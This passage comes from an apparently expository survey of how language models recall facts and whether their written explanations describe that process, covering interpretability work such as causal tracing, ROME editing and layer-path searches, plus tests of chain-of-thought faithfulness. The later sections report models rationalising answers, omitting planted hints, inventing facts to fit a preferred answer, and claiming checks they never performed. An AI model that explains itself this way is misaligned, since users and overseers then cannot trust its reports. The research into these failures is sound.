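The view looks strongest when the stored knowledge has a structure that a model can follow in writing. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) asked models what medical code 57.95 stands for. A model trained to reason worked down through the classification, from the relevant chapter to the codes between 57.0 and 57.99, and then to 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. A model without this training answered directly and got it wrong.

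The researchers then told models without the training to follow such a path before answering multiple-choice questions about medical codes. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 54.1% when it answered directly, 63.2% when it explained its answer freely, and 71.7% when it followed the path. Its counterpart trained to reason scored 77.8% answering directly. DeepSeek-V3 had evidently stored much of what it needed, and writing out the path helped it reach the answer. Readers can also learn something from the path about how the model reached that answer.

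Few facts have a fixed place in a classification, as medical codes do, and training that improves recall doesn't necessarily make the reasoning more informative. Ma and Hewitt trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers and applying a small penalty for bad formatting. They didn't constrain how the model reasoned. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on a lenient measure, and it also improved on other sets of questions.

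After training, the model's reasoning was only slightly longer and did not look consistently better. When asked which writer's early stories appeared in *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's entire reasoning was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." When asked in which country a certain dam is the largest hydroelectric plant, the trained model went through Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before returning to Mexico, the right answer. Ma and Hewitt conclude that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings up the memory, whether or not a person can make sense of it.

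Models can also improve without writing any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct answers while instructing them to answer directly. The researchers removed test questions about facts that had appeared in training. Accuracy rose by about 27% on average relative to the original models, a larger gain than the original models got from reasoning step by step. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4%. But the models hardly improved on the very difficult SimpleQA questions.

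The training mostly made existing answers more likely. The original models could usually find, given 256 attempts, the facts that the trained models gave straight away. Written reasoning is therefore one way to reach a fact that is hard to recall, but a model can learn to recall many facts without it.

### A cue or a premise

When a detective infers from muddy boots that someone walked in the garden, the boots are a premise, because they are evidence for the conclusion. A smell that brings back a childhood holiday is only a cue, because it causes the memory without being evidence for it. The facts in a chain of thought can be premises or cues, and the words may look the same in both cases.

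Listing Nepal's first nine kings before naming the tenth, Birendra, helps the model keep count and reach the right place in a familiar sequence, much as a person may have to sing the start of a song to remember the next line. The list therefore helps explain why the model recalled Birendra. Someone who doubted the answer would need other evidence, because the first nine names don't imply the tenth.

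It is also uncertain whether the model uses such facts as statements at all. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, inserted ready-made chains of thought into a model's context and scrambled them to different degrees. These are the results for one pair of models on 1,500 difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Reasoning supplied to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
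| None | 49.9% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original | 84.2% |

The order of the argument hardly mattered, and even jumbled words gave more than half of the benefit. Deleting sentences that announced the answer made little or no difference. Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words themselves and from short runs of words. On this account, "Bir Bikram Shah" might help a model retrieve a king's full name whether or not it appears in a true sentence about Nepal.

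They tested exam-style and mathematical questions, so their account may not apply to recalling single facts. Shuffling the words in the fact lists that Gekhman and colleagues used would be a good test. If the shuffled lists helped recall as much as the originals, the model would be using them as cue words rather than as statements.

They also found that Wikipedia passages on the same topic, about as long as the reasoning, gave almost no benefit, which complicates any simple account of priming. Helpful text seems to need words chosen for the particular question, and a model that writes its own reasoning has to choose them. This leaves open why the model listed the kings of Nepal rather than the country's mountains. Nisbett and Wilson raised the same problem about the uncle's surname.

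### Which "why" the text can answer

A chain of thought is most informative about the cue. It can show that a model listed nine kings before naming the tenth, which no one could tell from the question and answer alone. But it doesn't show which parts helped. Gekhman and colleagues had to extract the facts and run the model again to find out, and in the Pennington case the benefit may have come from the extra computation alone. Researchers also have to test case by case whether an answer depends on the written reasoning at all.

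The length of the reasoning text can also indicate how reliably a model recalls a fact. Before its extra training, Ma and Hewitt's model wrote an average of 41 tokens of reasoning on trivia questions it got right and 174 on those it got wrong. A reader can use length this way without trusting any claims in the text about the model's memory.

The model's written reasoning is a weaker guide to the grounds for its answer. The model may mention facts that support the answer, such as the Boardwalk's reputation for hosting new bands, but it recalled those facts from the same weights, and they may be false. The text also doesn't show where in its training the model learned the answer.

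The reasoning text is only a partial account of how the model recalled a fact, because it covers only the steps the model wrote down, and some of what it describes never happens. Gekhman and colleagues often found plans to search the web in the reasoning of models that had no access to search. Even when the written steps are real, each recalled name or fact comes from computation inside the network. The list of kings shows that the model retrieved "Birendra" after the ninth name, but we can only find out how it got from the ninth name to the tenth by looking inside the model.

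## Does recalling a fact have intermediate steps that words could describe?

If a model recalls a fact without writing any reasoning, the only steps it can report are those that took place inside the network. If the network goes from "Space Needle" to "Seattle" in a single step, a truthful model could say only that it just knew. Since 2020, researchers have been looking for intermediate steps, mostly by running small open models on sentences missing their last word, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of".

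### Memories in the MLP blocks

An early proposal was that a transformer keeps its facts in its MLP blocks. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described each block as a list of paired keys and values:

MLP(*x*) = *f*(*x* · *K*ᵀ) · *V*

Here *x* is the vector at one position. Each row of *K* is a key, which responds to a pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding row of *V* is a value, which makes certain next words more likely. The function *f* sets negative match strengths to zero. If a text matches two keys with strengths of 1.5 and 0.2, the block adds 1.5 times the first key's value and 0.2 times the second's. These keys and values are trained weights, unlike those in the KV cache.

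The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern in every key's passages. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

Words could describe a memory with a recognisable trigger. But a typical passage activated hundreds of these memories in every layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the word a block ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it. Naming one memory would therefore rarely explain what the block did.

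The idea that MLPs store facts is still current, though not in the form of one fact per neuron. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that storing facts in individual neurons would waste capacity. They prove that MLPs can store facts at close to the best rate information theory allows if each fact is spread across the whole matrix.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the point at which a model retrieves a particular fact.

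1. Run the model on the Space Needle prompt and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector at one word and one layer. Measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 factual statements, noise lowered the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last word of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP blocks' contributions at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last word of its name.

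They then tested this by rewriting facts. Their method, called Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one matrix *W* in an MLP block as a memory that returns the value *Wk* when it receives the key *k*. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs a key *k*\* that stands for the Space Needle and a value *v*\* that leads to "Paris". The key is an average of the block's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts. An optimiser finds the value by searching for an output that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what sort of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. ROME then replaces *W* with

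*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* summarises which keys are common in ordinary text. When the new matrix multiplies *k*\*, the added term contributes *v*\* − *Wk*\*, so the total is *v*\*. Other keys should produce almost the same output as before. For example, if *C* is the 2×2 identity matrix and *k*\* is (1, 0), the edit changes only the first column of *W*, so the key (0, 1) still produces its old value. The edit has rank one because the added term is a single column multiplied by a single row.

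On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the required answer 99.8% of the time after editing with ROME, up from 22.2% before. With invented facts, the edits also worked when the prompt was reworded, and they mostly left answers about other subjects unchanged. Rival methods tended to achieve only one of these.

If this account were complete, recall would have one identifiable step, which takes in "Space Needle" and outputs "Seattle". Describing that step would only restate the fact.

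### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information about the subject reaches the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They describe three stages of recall, illustrated here with the Space Needle prompt.

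1. **Subject enrichment.** In the early layers, MLP blocks add information about the Space Needle to the vector at "Needle".
2. **Relation propagation.** Attention carries the request for a city to the final word, "of".
3. **Attribute extraction.** In later layers, attention at "of" draws "Seattle" out of the vector at "Needle".

To test for enrichment, the researchers converted the subject's vector into its 50 highest-scoring words and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share of matching words rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Avenger". Cancelling the early MLP updates cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

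They found the order of the other two stages by stopping the final word from attending to earlier words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words that express the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject in later layers lowered it by up to 60%. The final word therefore seems to receive the request before the answer.

In the extraction step, attention updates the vector at the prompt's final position. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one of these updates favoured the eventual answer over every other word. That answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention was selecting it rather than passing on a word that already stood out.

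These measurements are limited because converting an internal vector into words is only approximate, particularly in early layers, and information may have moved between words before the layers the researchers blocked. Geva and colleagues also found subject-to-answer links in the weights of some attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention), so models don't store facts only in MLPs.

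The three stages are easy to put into words. A model could say that it brought up what it knew about the Space Needle, registered that the user wanted a city and picked out Seattle. This would be roughly true, but the same explanation would fit the Eiffel Tower and Paris equally well, and anyone who had read the research could give it without examining the model.

The mixture of information at "Needle" is more specific to this question. If it favours words such as "tower" and "Washington", a model might mention them. But finding these words there doesn't show that any of them led to "Seattle". The model may have retrieved them alongside the answer, as other things it stores about the building.

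### An answer that several parts add up to

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that several components each push the model towards the answer, and that most of them could not produce it alone. The three-stage account, by contrast, suggests that a single component delivers the answer. They mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, another small open model, using a hand-written set of facts.

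Some attention heads draw on the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the question. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball". Other heads draw on the relation, so when a prompt is about a country's capital, they promote many cities by about the same amount regardless of the country. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks also promote many answers of the right kind.

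The model adds these contributions to score each possible next word. The invented numbers below show how this could work for the Space Needle.

| Next word | Added by "Space Needle" | Added by "city" | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Washington | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Seattle" scores highest because it is the only word that both sources support. Its score is 2 higher than that of "Washington", which makes it about seven times as likely because probabilities grow exponentially with the score.

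The model does not first narrow the answer to cities in Washington State and then select one. An accurate explanation would have to describe many contributions that all raised the score of "Seattle".

The separation may be less clean in larger models, because Chughtai and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that the relation heads there depend more on the subject. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten most likely words, though it usually ranked first.

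Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found a similar mixture in small transformers trained on random facts. Each subject's vector came to hold all of its attributes at once, and the MLP selected the one that the question asked for. The researchers then gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts, without retraining the MLP. The MLP retrieved many of the new answers, so it had not merely stored the old ones.

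When the models' vectors were too small to hold all the facts, about 80% of the errors were true attributes of the right subject, but not the ones asked for. We would expect this kind of mistake if a model retrieves a subject's attributes together and then selects one. But the causal tests used single-layer models. In five real language models, Ravfogel and colleagues showed only that a probe could read many attributes from the subject's vector, most accurately in the middle and later layers.

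### A location that moves

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where models store facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows the largest effect.

The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be located outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing the usual layers still changed those facts.

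An edit can therefore succeed without replacing a fact where the model stores it. In an example from *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, by Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), GPT-2 XL normally completes "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and "South" becomes the most likely next word at layer 42 of 48. After a ROME edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the most likely next word at layer 24. The edit apparently added a strong new signal instead of changing how the model usually recalls the birthplace.

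Benz and colleagues also reworded prompts about the same fact and found that the layer with the strongest tracing effect changed.

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |
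| In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of | 14 |

In the two prompts that end with "downtown", "Seattle" was among the model's ten most likely words by layer 3. The researchers think this came from a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because the effect disappeared in the last wording. So even for a single fact, different wordings may trigger different associations.

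These examples count against treating a fact as an entry stored at a fixed location, though they are few, hand-picked and from one old model, and the traced layers tended to fall in the same general region. Either tracing is too imprecise to find the location, or how the model reaches the answer depends on how the user asks.

### Several layers and several routes

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer, rather than for the layer that holds the fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

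One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model completes with "German". They first find out when the model has finished processing the name, using an operation called lock. It copies the vectors at the subject's words from one layer into every later layer:

*O*(*e*, *ℓ* + *k*) ← *O*(*e*, *ℓ*) for every *k* > 0

Here *O*(*e*, *ℓ*) is the output of layer *ℓ* at the subject's words, *e*. Locking this output prevents any further processing of "Angela Merkel". The necessary processing ends at the earliest layer where the output can be locked and the model still answers "German".

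A second operation, isolate, tests whether the model needs all the layers before that point. It sends the information about Merkel only through a chosen set of layers, each receiving the output of the previous chosen layer. The layers in between receive vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

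Testing every possible set of layers would take too long, so the researchers use a greedy search, which takes the longest jump it can at each step. In the Merkel example it goes as follows:

1. Locking shows that the processing is complete by layer 9.
2. Jumping from the embedding, the subject's initial vector, straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English". Layer 4 is the furthest jump that still gives "German", so layer 4 joins the path.
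3. From layer 4, the furthest successful jump is to layer 8, which joins the path as well.
4. The search continues until locking the newest layer gives "German" or the path reaches layer 9.

The researchers then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking had identified, and found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen.

| Average for each path | Llama, main | Llama, alternative | Qwen, main | Qwen, alternative |
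|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Recalling a fact needed about five layers on average in Llama and seven in Qwen, not counting the embedding. The main path skipped at least one layer in 78.6% of cases in Qwen and 33.1% in Llama. The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title therefore describes Qwen's ordinary recall much better than Llama's.

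The final vectors in a path often weren't enough to produce the correct answer. When Hochman and colleagues copied only those vectors into the later layers and replaced everything earlier, Llama no longer gave the correct answer in 44.5% of cases, and Qwen in 56.05%. About half of Llama's main paths also depended on some layer along the way sending information directly to later words. A model may therefore need several states at once, which makes it harder to identify one as the intermediate result.

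The researchers also tested whether the vectors along a path could be put into words. They inserted each vector into a prompt that asks the model to describe something, and checked whether the model gave the subject's full name. At least one vector led the model to do so in only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. For alternative paths, the rates were 9.1% and 6.6%.

The models could evidently retrieve "German" without passing through a state that this tool could read as "Angela Merkel". The remaining paths may still have contained something describable, since the test checked only for the subject's name and a better tool might find more. Finding the name would not have explained much anyway, because "Angela Merkel" was already in the question.

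Hochman and colleagues say their greedy search will have missed some paths, so models probably have more than it found. They also don't know whether models use the deeper paths in ordinary runs. These paths might be leftovers from training that work only when researchers force the model to use them. The depth of the alternative paths also depends partly on the method. When skipped layers received vectors from the path itself instead of from the prompt about Gates, path lengths hardly changed, but Llama's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93.

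A different method does find states that words can describe. Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited Gemma-2-2B so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then compared the features that were active before and after. The features that changed included some for the two cities' history, geography and associations, as well as their names. Changing a single feature rarely affected the answer much, but changing a large group together did. The tool for identifying features was also less reliable on the edited fact, so the features it found for the new answer are less trustworthy than those it found for the old one.

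### When a question has a middle step

Answering a two-hop question can involve an intermediate step that is easy to name, such as "Texas" when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues analysed that answer with the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces the MLP blocks with a more readable component trained to imitate them. Researchers can then map which features contribute to the answer.

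The map showed "Dallas" activating features for Texas. These combined with features that promote naming a capital to produce "Austin". Because the map comes from an imitation of the model, the researchers also tested it on the model itself by replacing the Texas features with California ones.

If the model explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, the explanation would match what happened, but anyone who knew the geography could give the same explanation.

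Models don't always take this middle step. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier research finding that models that answer such questions correctly sometimes go straight from the question to the answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, likewise found that models often take shortcuts instead of recalling the facts each step requires. Strengthening recall of those facts improved the models' reasoning.

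*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the middle entity became readable first, as expected. It was prominent at the words for the first relation by layer 5, and the final answer started to become more likely at the words for the second relation only after that.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found a less orderly pattern in questions that GPT-J answered correctly. On three-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last word at layer 5 on average, while the two middle entities did so only around layers 10 and 11. On two-hop questions, the middle entity became readable slightly before the answer at the last word (layer 7.8 against 8.4), but slightly after it at the subject (4.4 against 3.8). A middle entity that appears after the answer can't have produced it, but these are averages over different questions, and a model might use an entity before this kind of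 test can read it.

The ability to take two steps internally also seems to develop late in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested newly trained models on a very simple two-hop question about a birth year, without letting them write out the name of the intermediate person. Most did little better than guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, began to succeed, and their advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's success with the Dallas question shows that a commercial model can take two steps internally, but it doesn't show how regularly this happens.

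Ravfogel and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this is hard. If each subject has 16 relations, there are 256 possible two-hop questions about it and 4,096 three-hop questions. To answer them without writing any intermediate steps, a model needs either MLPs wide enough to look up every fact at each step or vectors large enough to hold all the possible chains of relations from each subject. If it writes down each intermediate entity, it only has to recall one fact at a time, and readers can also see the steps.

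Even a clear intermediate step leaves part of the recall unexplained. "Texas" explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin, but getting from Dallas to Texas is itself single-hop recall.

### A reason that may not be unique

In the models that researchers have examined, recall takes several layers, and interfering with them changes the answer, so "Space Needle" does not turn into "Seattle" in a single step. The view that recall leaves nothing to report is more plausible if it means that the intermediate steps have no names. So far, researchers can describe the stages that most factual questions share, or list the layers that a particular fact needs. They have not found a step leading to "Seattle" that can be named, as "Texas" can be named as a step leading to "Austin".

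The statement that "German" required layers 4 and 8 would be faithful, but it would not explain why the answer was "German" and not "French". The explainers that learned to predict patching results have the same limitation.

Redundancy also means there may be no single reason to report. If many components push towards "Seattle", as they did in Pythia, an explanation that names only one of them is incomplete. If one route produces the answer and a second would take over only if the first failed, an explanation that names the first route is correct. But a researcher who tested that explanation by disabling the first route might still see the model answer "Seattle", and wrongly conclude that the explanation was false.

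The case for unnamed steps rests partly on the limits of current tools, so a new finding could overturn it. Suppose researchers found a state for "Pacific Northwest" between "Space Needle" and "Seattle", and replacing it with one for "New England" made the model answer "Boston". If similar replacements worked for many facts and in several models, they would show that many apparently single-hop questions have a middle step that words can describe. The geographical features that Friedman and Song found would be a good place to start looking. The case against a single reason would weaken if researchers showed that ordinary recall uses only one of the available routes.

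## Are explanations less faithful for facts than for symbolic tasks?

We might expect language models to explain recalled facts less faithfully than symbolic tasks, such as arithmetic, algebra and formal logic, which they can solve by applying rules to symbols. Someone who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper can point to the partial products, but when a model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle, researchers have yet to find an intermediate step that anyone could name.

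Some large comparisons fit this expectation. But a model can also misdescribe how it added two small numbers, and factual questions often differ from symbolic ones in difficulty as well as subject. The answer also depends on how researchers test an explanation, because common tests measure different things.

### Five tests of a chain of thought

| Test | What researchers do | What counts against the explanation |
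|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the text short and ask for an answer | The model already gives its final answer |
| Inserted error | Put a mistake into one step | The answer stays the same |
| Filler | Replace the text with dots | The answer stays the same |
| Planted hint | Add a hint that points to one option | The model switches to that option without crediting the hint |
| Unlearning | Retrain the model to lose what one step states | The answer stays the same |

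Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains of thought short after each sentence and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stops changing after the third of ten sentences, the model probably wrote the other seven to support a conclusion it had already reached. They call this post-hoc reasoning, but point out that it can still be faithful. For example, if a model settles on "Paris" before it writes anything, the explanation "I already knew the answer" would be true.

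Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted hint in the same year. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues used a later version in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025). They told models that a Stanford professor favoured a randomly chosen option, or placed that option in an answer field at the top of the prompt. They examined only the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, and the text had to credit the hint for the answer, not just mention the professor. This test can show that an explanation leaves out one important influence, but not whether the rest of it is true.

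The tests can give conflicting results for the same explanation. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the filler test to explanations that had failed the hint test, replacing each with three dots. If the answer then changes, the model had relied on the explanation, even though the explanation never mentioned the hint.

Unlearning is the most relevant test for recalled facts, because it changes the weights instead of the text. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, take one step of an explanation, train the model to forget it, and check whether the answer changes. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) gives the main part of the training loss:

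*L* = (2/*β*) 𝔼[log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)ᵝ)]

Here *p*₀ is the probability the original model gives the step, *p* is the probability after retraining, and *β* is a constant. With *β* = 1, the loss is about 1.39 at the start, when *p* equals *p*₀, and falls to about 0.19 when the step has become ten times less likely. A second term penalises changes in the model's predictions on steps from other explanations, so that retraining removes as little other knowledge as possible.

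Tutek and colleagues tested four models on four sets of multiple-choice questions and could often change a model's answer by making it unlearn a key reasoning step. The steps that mattered did not closely match the steps people found plausible. However, a changed answer does not necessarily mean the model had relied on the unlearned step. Training a model to forget that Paris is the seat of the French government might also weaken its memory that Paris is the capital, even if the model never used the first fact to recall the second.

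### Where written reasoning helps

A chain of thought can be part of how a model reached an answer only if writing it makes some difference. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers that tested models with and without a chain of thought.

| Type of task | Average gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
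| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| All other types | 0.7 points |

They then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 41.6 points on harder mathematics. On MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

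To find out why, the researchers separated planning a solution from carrying it out. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. A plan would be to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short program, then either answer straight away, work through the program in writing, or pass it to a computer to run. Having the plan accounted for little of the benefit. Working through it in writing helped much more, and running the program usually worked best. So writing out the steps seems to help mainly by letting the model keep track of intermediate results.

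This evidence is about accuracy. It makes a difference in faithfulness likely but doesn't measure it. A model that gets a sum right only when it writes down the partial results probably uses them. If a model answers a factual question equally well with or without written reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification added to an answer it already had.

Reasoning can help models recall facts, too. Sprague and colleagues studied models from 2024 that they had prompted to reason, but Gekhman and colleagues later found that models trained to reason recalled more facts when they did so. Multiple steps alone don't explain the benefit of reasoning, since a chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence.

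### Labelling explanations one at a time

The most direct evidence for a difference between factual and symbolic tasks comes from Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They had four models answer 100 questions each on logic, algebra and common misconceptions, plus 78 on biology, using a chain of thought. Two experts labelled the explanations in three rounds.

1. Each expert read the question, the explanation and the answer, and marked the explanation as faithful, unfaithful or uncertain. For unfaithful ones, they noted the reason and the steps at fault.
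2. They discussed the cases where they disagreed or had little confidence.
3. They checked each other's labels against eight signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipping a step or arguing only for the chosen option, and discarded any case they still couldn't settle.

The experts' final labels agreed closely, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 81 to 97 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. The experts labelled 389 of the 1,183 explanations (33%) unfaithful.

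The experts judged explanations unfaithful more often for misconceptions and biology than for logic and algebra, but the rates also varied widely within a subject. In algebra, they judged 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's explanations and 26% of Qwen2.5-7B's to be unfaithful, although Qwen got more answers right. In logic, the rate was 18% for easy questions and 38% for hard ones. In biology, it was 20% for questions similar to what the models had seen in training and 74% for unfamiliar ones.

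Wrong answers account for part of the difference between subjects. The experts found unfaithful explanations for 52% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones, so a subject in which models make more mistakes will tend to have a higher rate. The counts that Shen and colleagues give for each subject, together with their totals, allow a comparison among wrong answers alone:

| Wrong answers | Logic and algebra | Misconceptions and biology |
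|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanation | 84 | 105 |
| Unfaithful explanation | 81 | 123 |
| Share unfaithful | 49% | 54% |

The models gave more wrong answers about misconceptions and biology, even though there were fewer of these questions. Among wrong answers alone, the gap between the subjects is just five percentage points.

The labels are also limited in a more basic way, because the experts judged only whether the text looked like genuine reasoning and never looked inside the models. One question asked what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, and correctly concluded that it had not originally stood for any phrase. The experts marked this as unfaithful because they thought the conclusion overturned the earlier steps without explanation. But the conclusion follows naturally from the Greek origin, and the text alone can't show how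 the model reached it.

The experts' labels also did not consistently agree with the results of inserting errors. For Llama, the two agreed fairly well on algebra (a kappa of 54) but poorly on misconceptions (10). For Qwen, they agreed poorly on both, though slightly better on misconceptions (19) than on algebra (11).

### Different dates for the same film

A model might also recall whichever facts suit the answer it is going to give. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. A consistent model should say yes to one and no to the other.

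They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions.

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or towards "no" by at least 5%.
3. The question it did worse on was one where the correct answer went against this leaning.

Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time to a question where "no" is right, and 80% of the time to the reverse question, where "no" is wrong. Its accuracy is 90% on the first question and 20% on the second. If it also tends to answer "no" to questions about release dates in general, the pair counts as unfaithful.

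Rates ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. In many of these pairs, the model gave different facts in its two explanations, such as two release dates for the same film, each supporting the answer it gave. In others, it changed its argument. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, and it compared their hemispheres and correctly said no. When asked the reverse, it said the comparison made little sense for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again.

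This looks like rationalisation, but Arcuschin and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls. The tracing results that shift with a prompt's wording make this plausible. If a model recalls the wrong date and reasons correctly from it, its explanation is faithful even though the date is wrong.

In the typical model, 52% of unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts but the same argument, so differences in recall could explain them. Another 18% had the same facts but different arguments, which differences in recall can't explain. The researchers still favour rationalisation as the explanation for most cases, because the errors consistently support the model's preferred answer and a probe could partly predict this bias from the model's internal values before it began to reason. They have not shown that the bias causes the model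 to recall the wrong date.

The same study found misleading explanations in mathematics. On problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, models sometimes reached the right answer through a step that didn't follow. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, had to find the powers *n* for which 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has positive whole-number solutions. It tried a single example for *n* = 2, then claimed to have examined the constraints carefully and ruled out every *n* above 1. In a separate conversation, the same model recognised the step as invalid. We can't compare the rates for facts and mathematics directly, because the researchers used different tests, but explanations can be unfaithful in symbolic tasks too.

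### How a model gets to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of 36 + 59, mentioned earlier, is harder still to reconcile with a simple divide, because the task is purely symbolic. The model gave the school method:

1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens and the carried 1: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.
3. The answer is 95.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model internally combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The estimate was near 92, and the last digit had to be 5 because one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the exact answer, found without carrying a 1.

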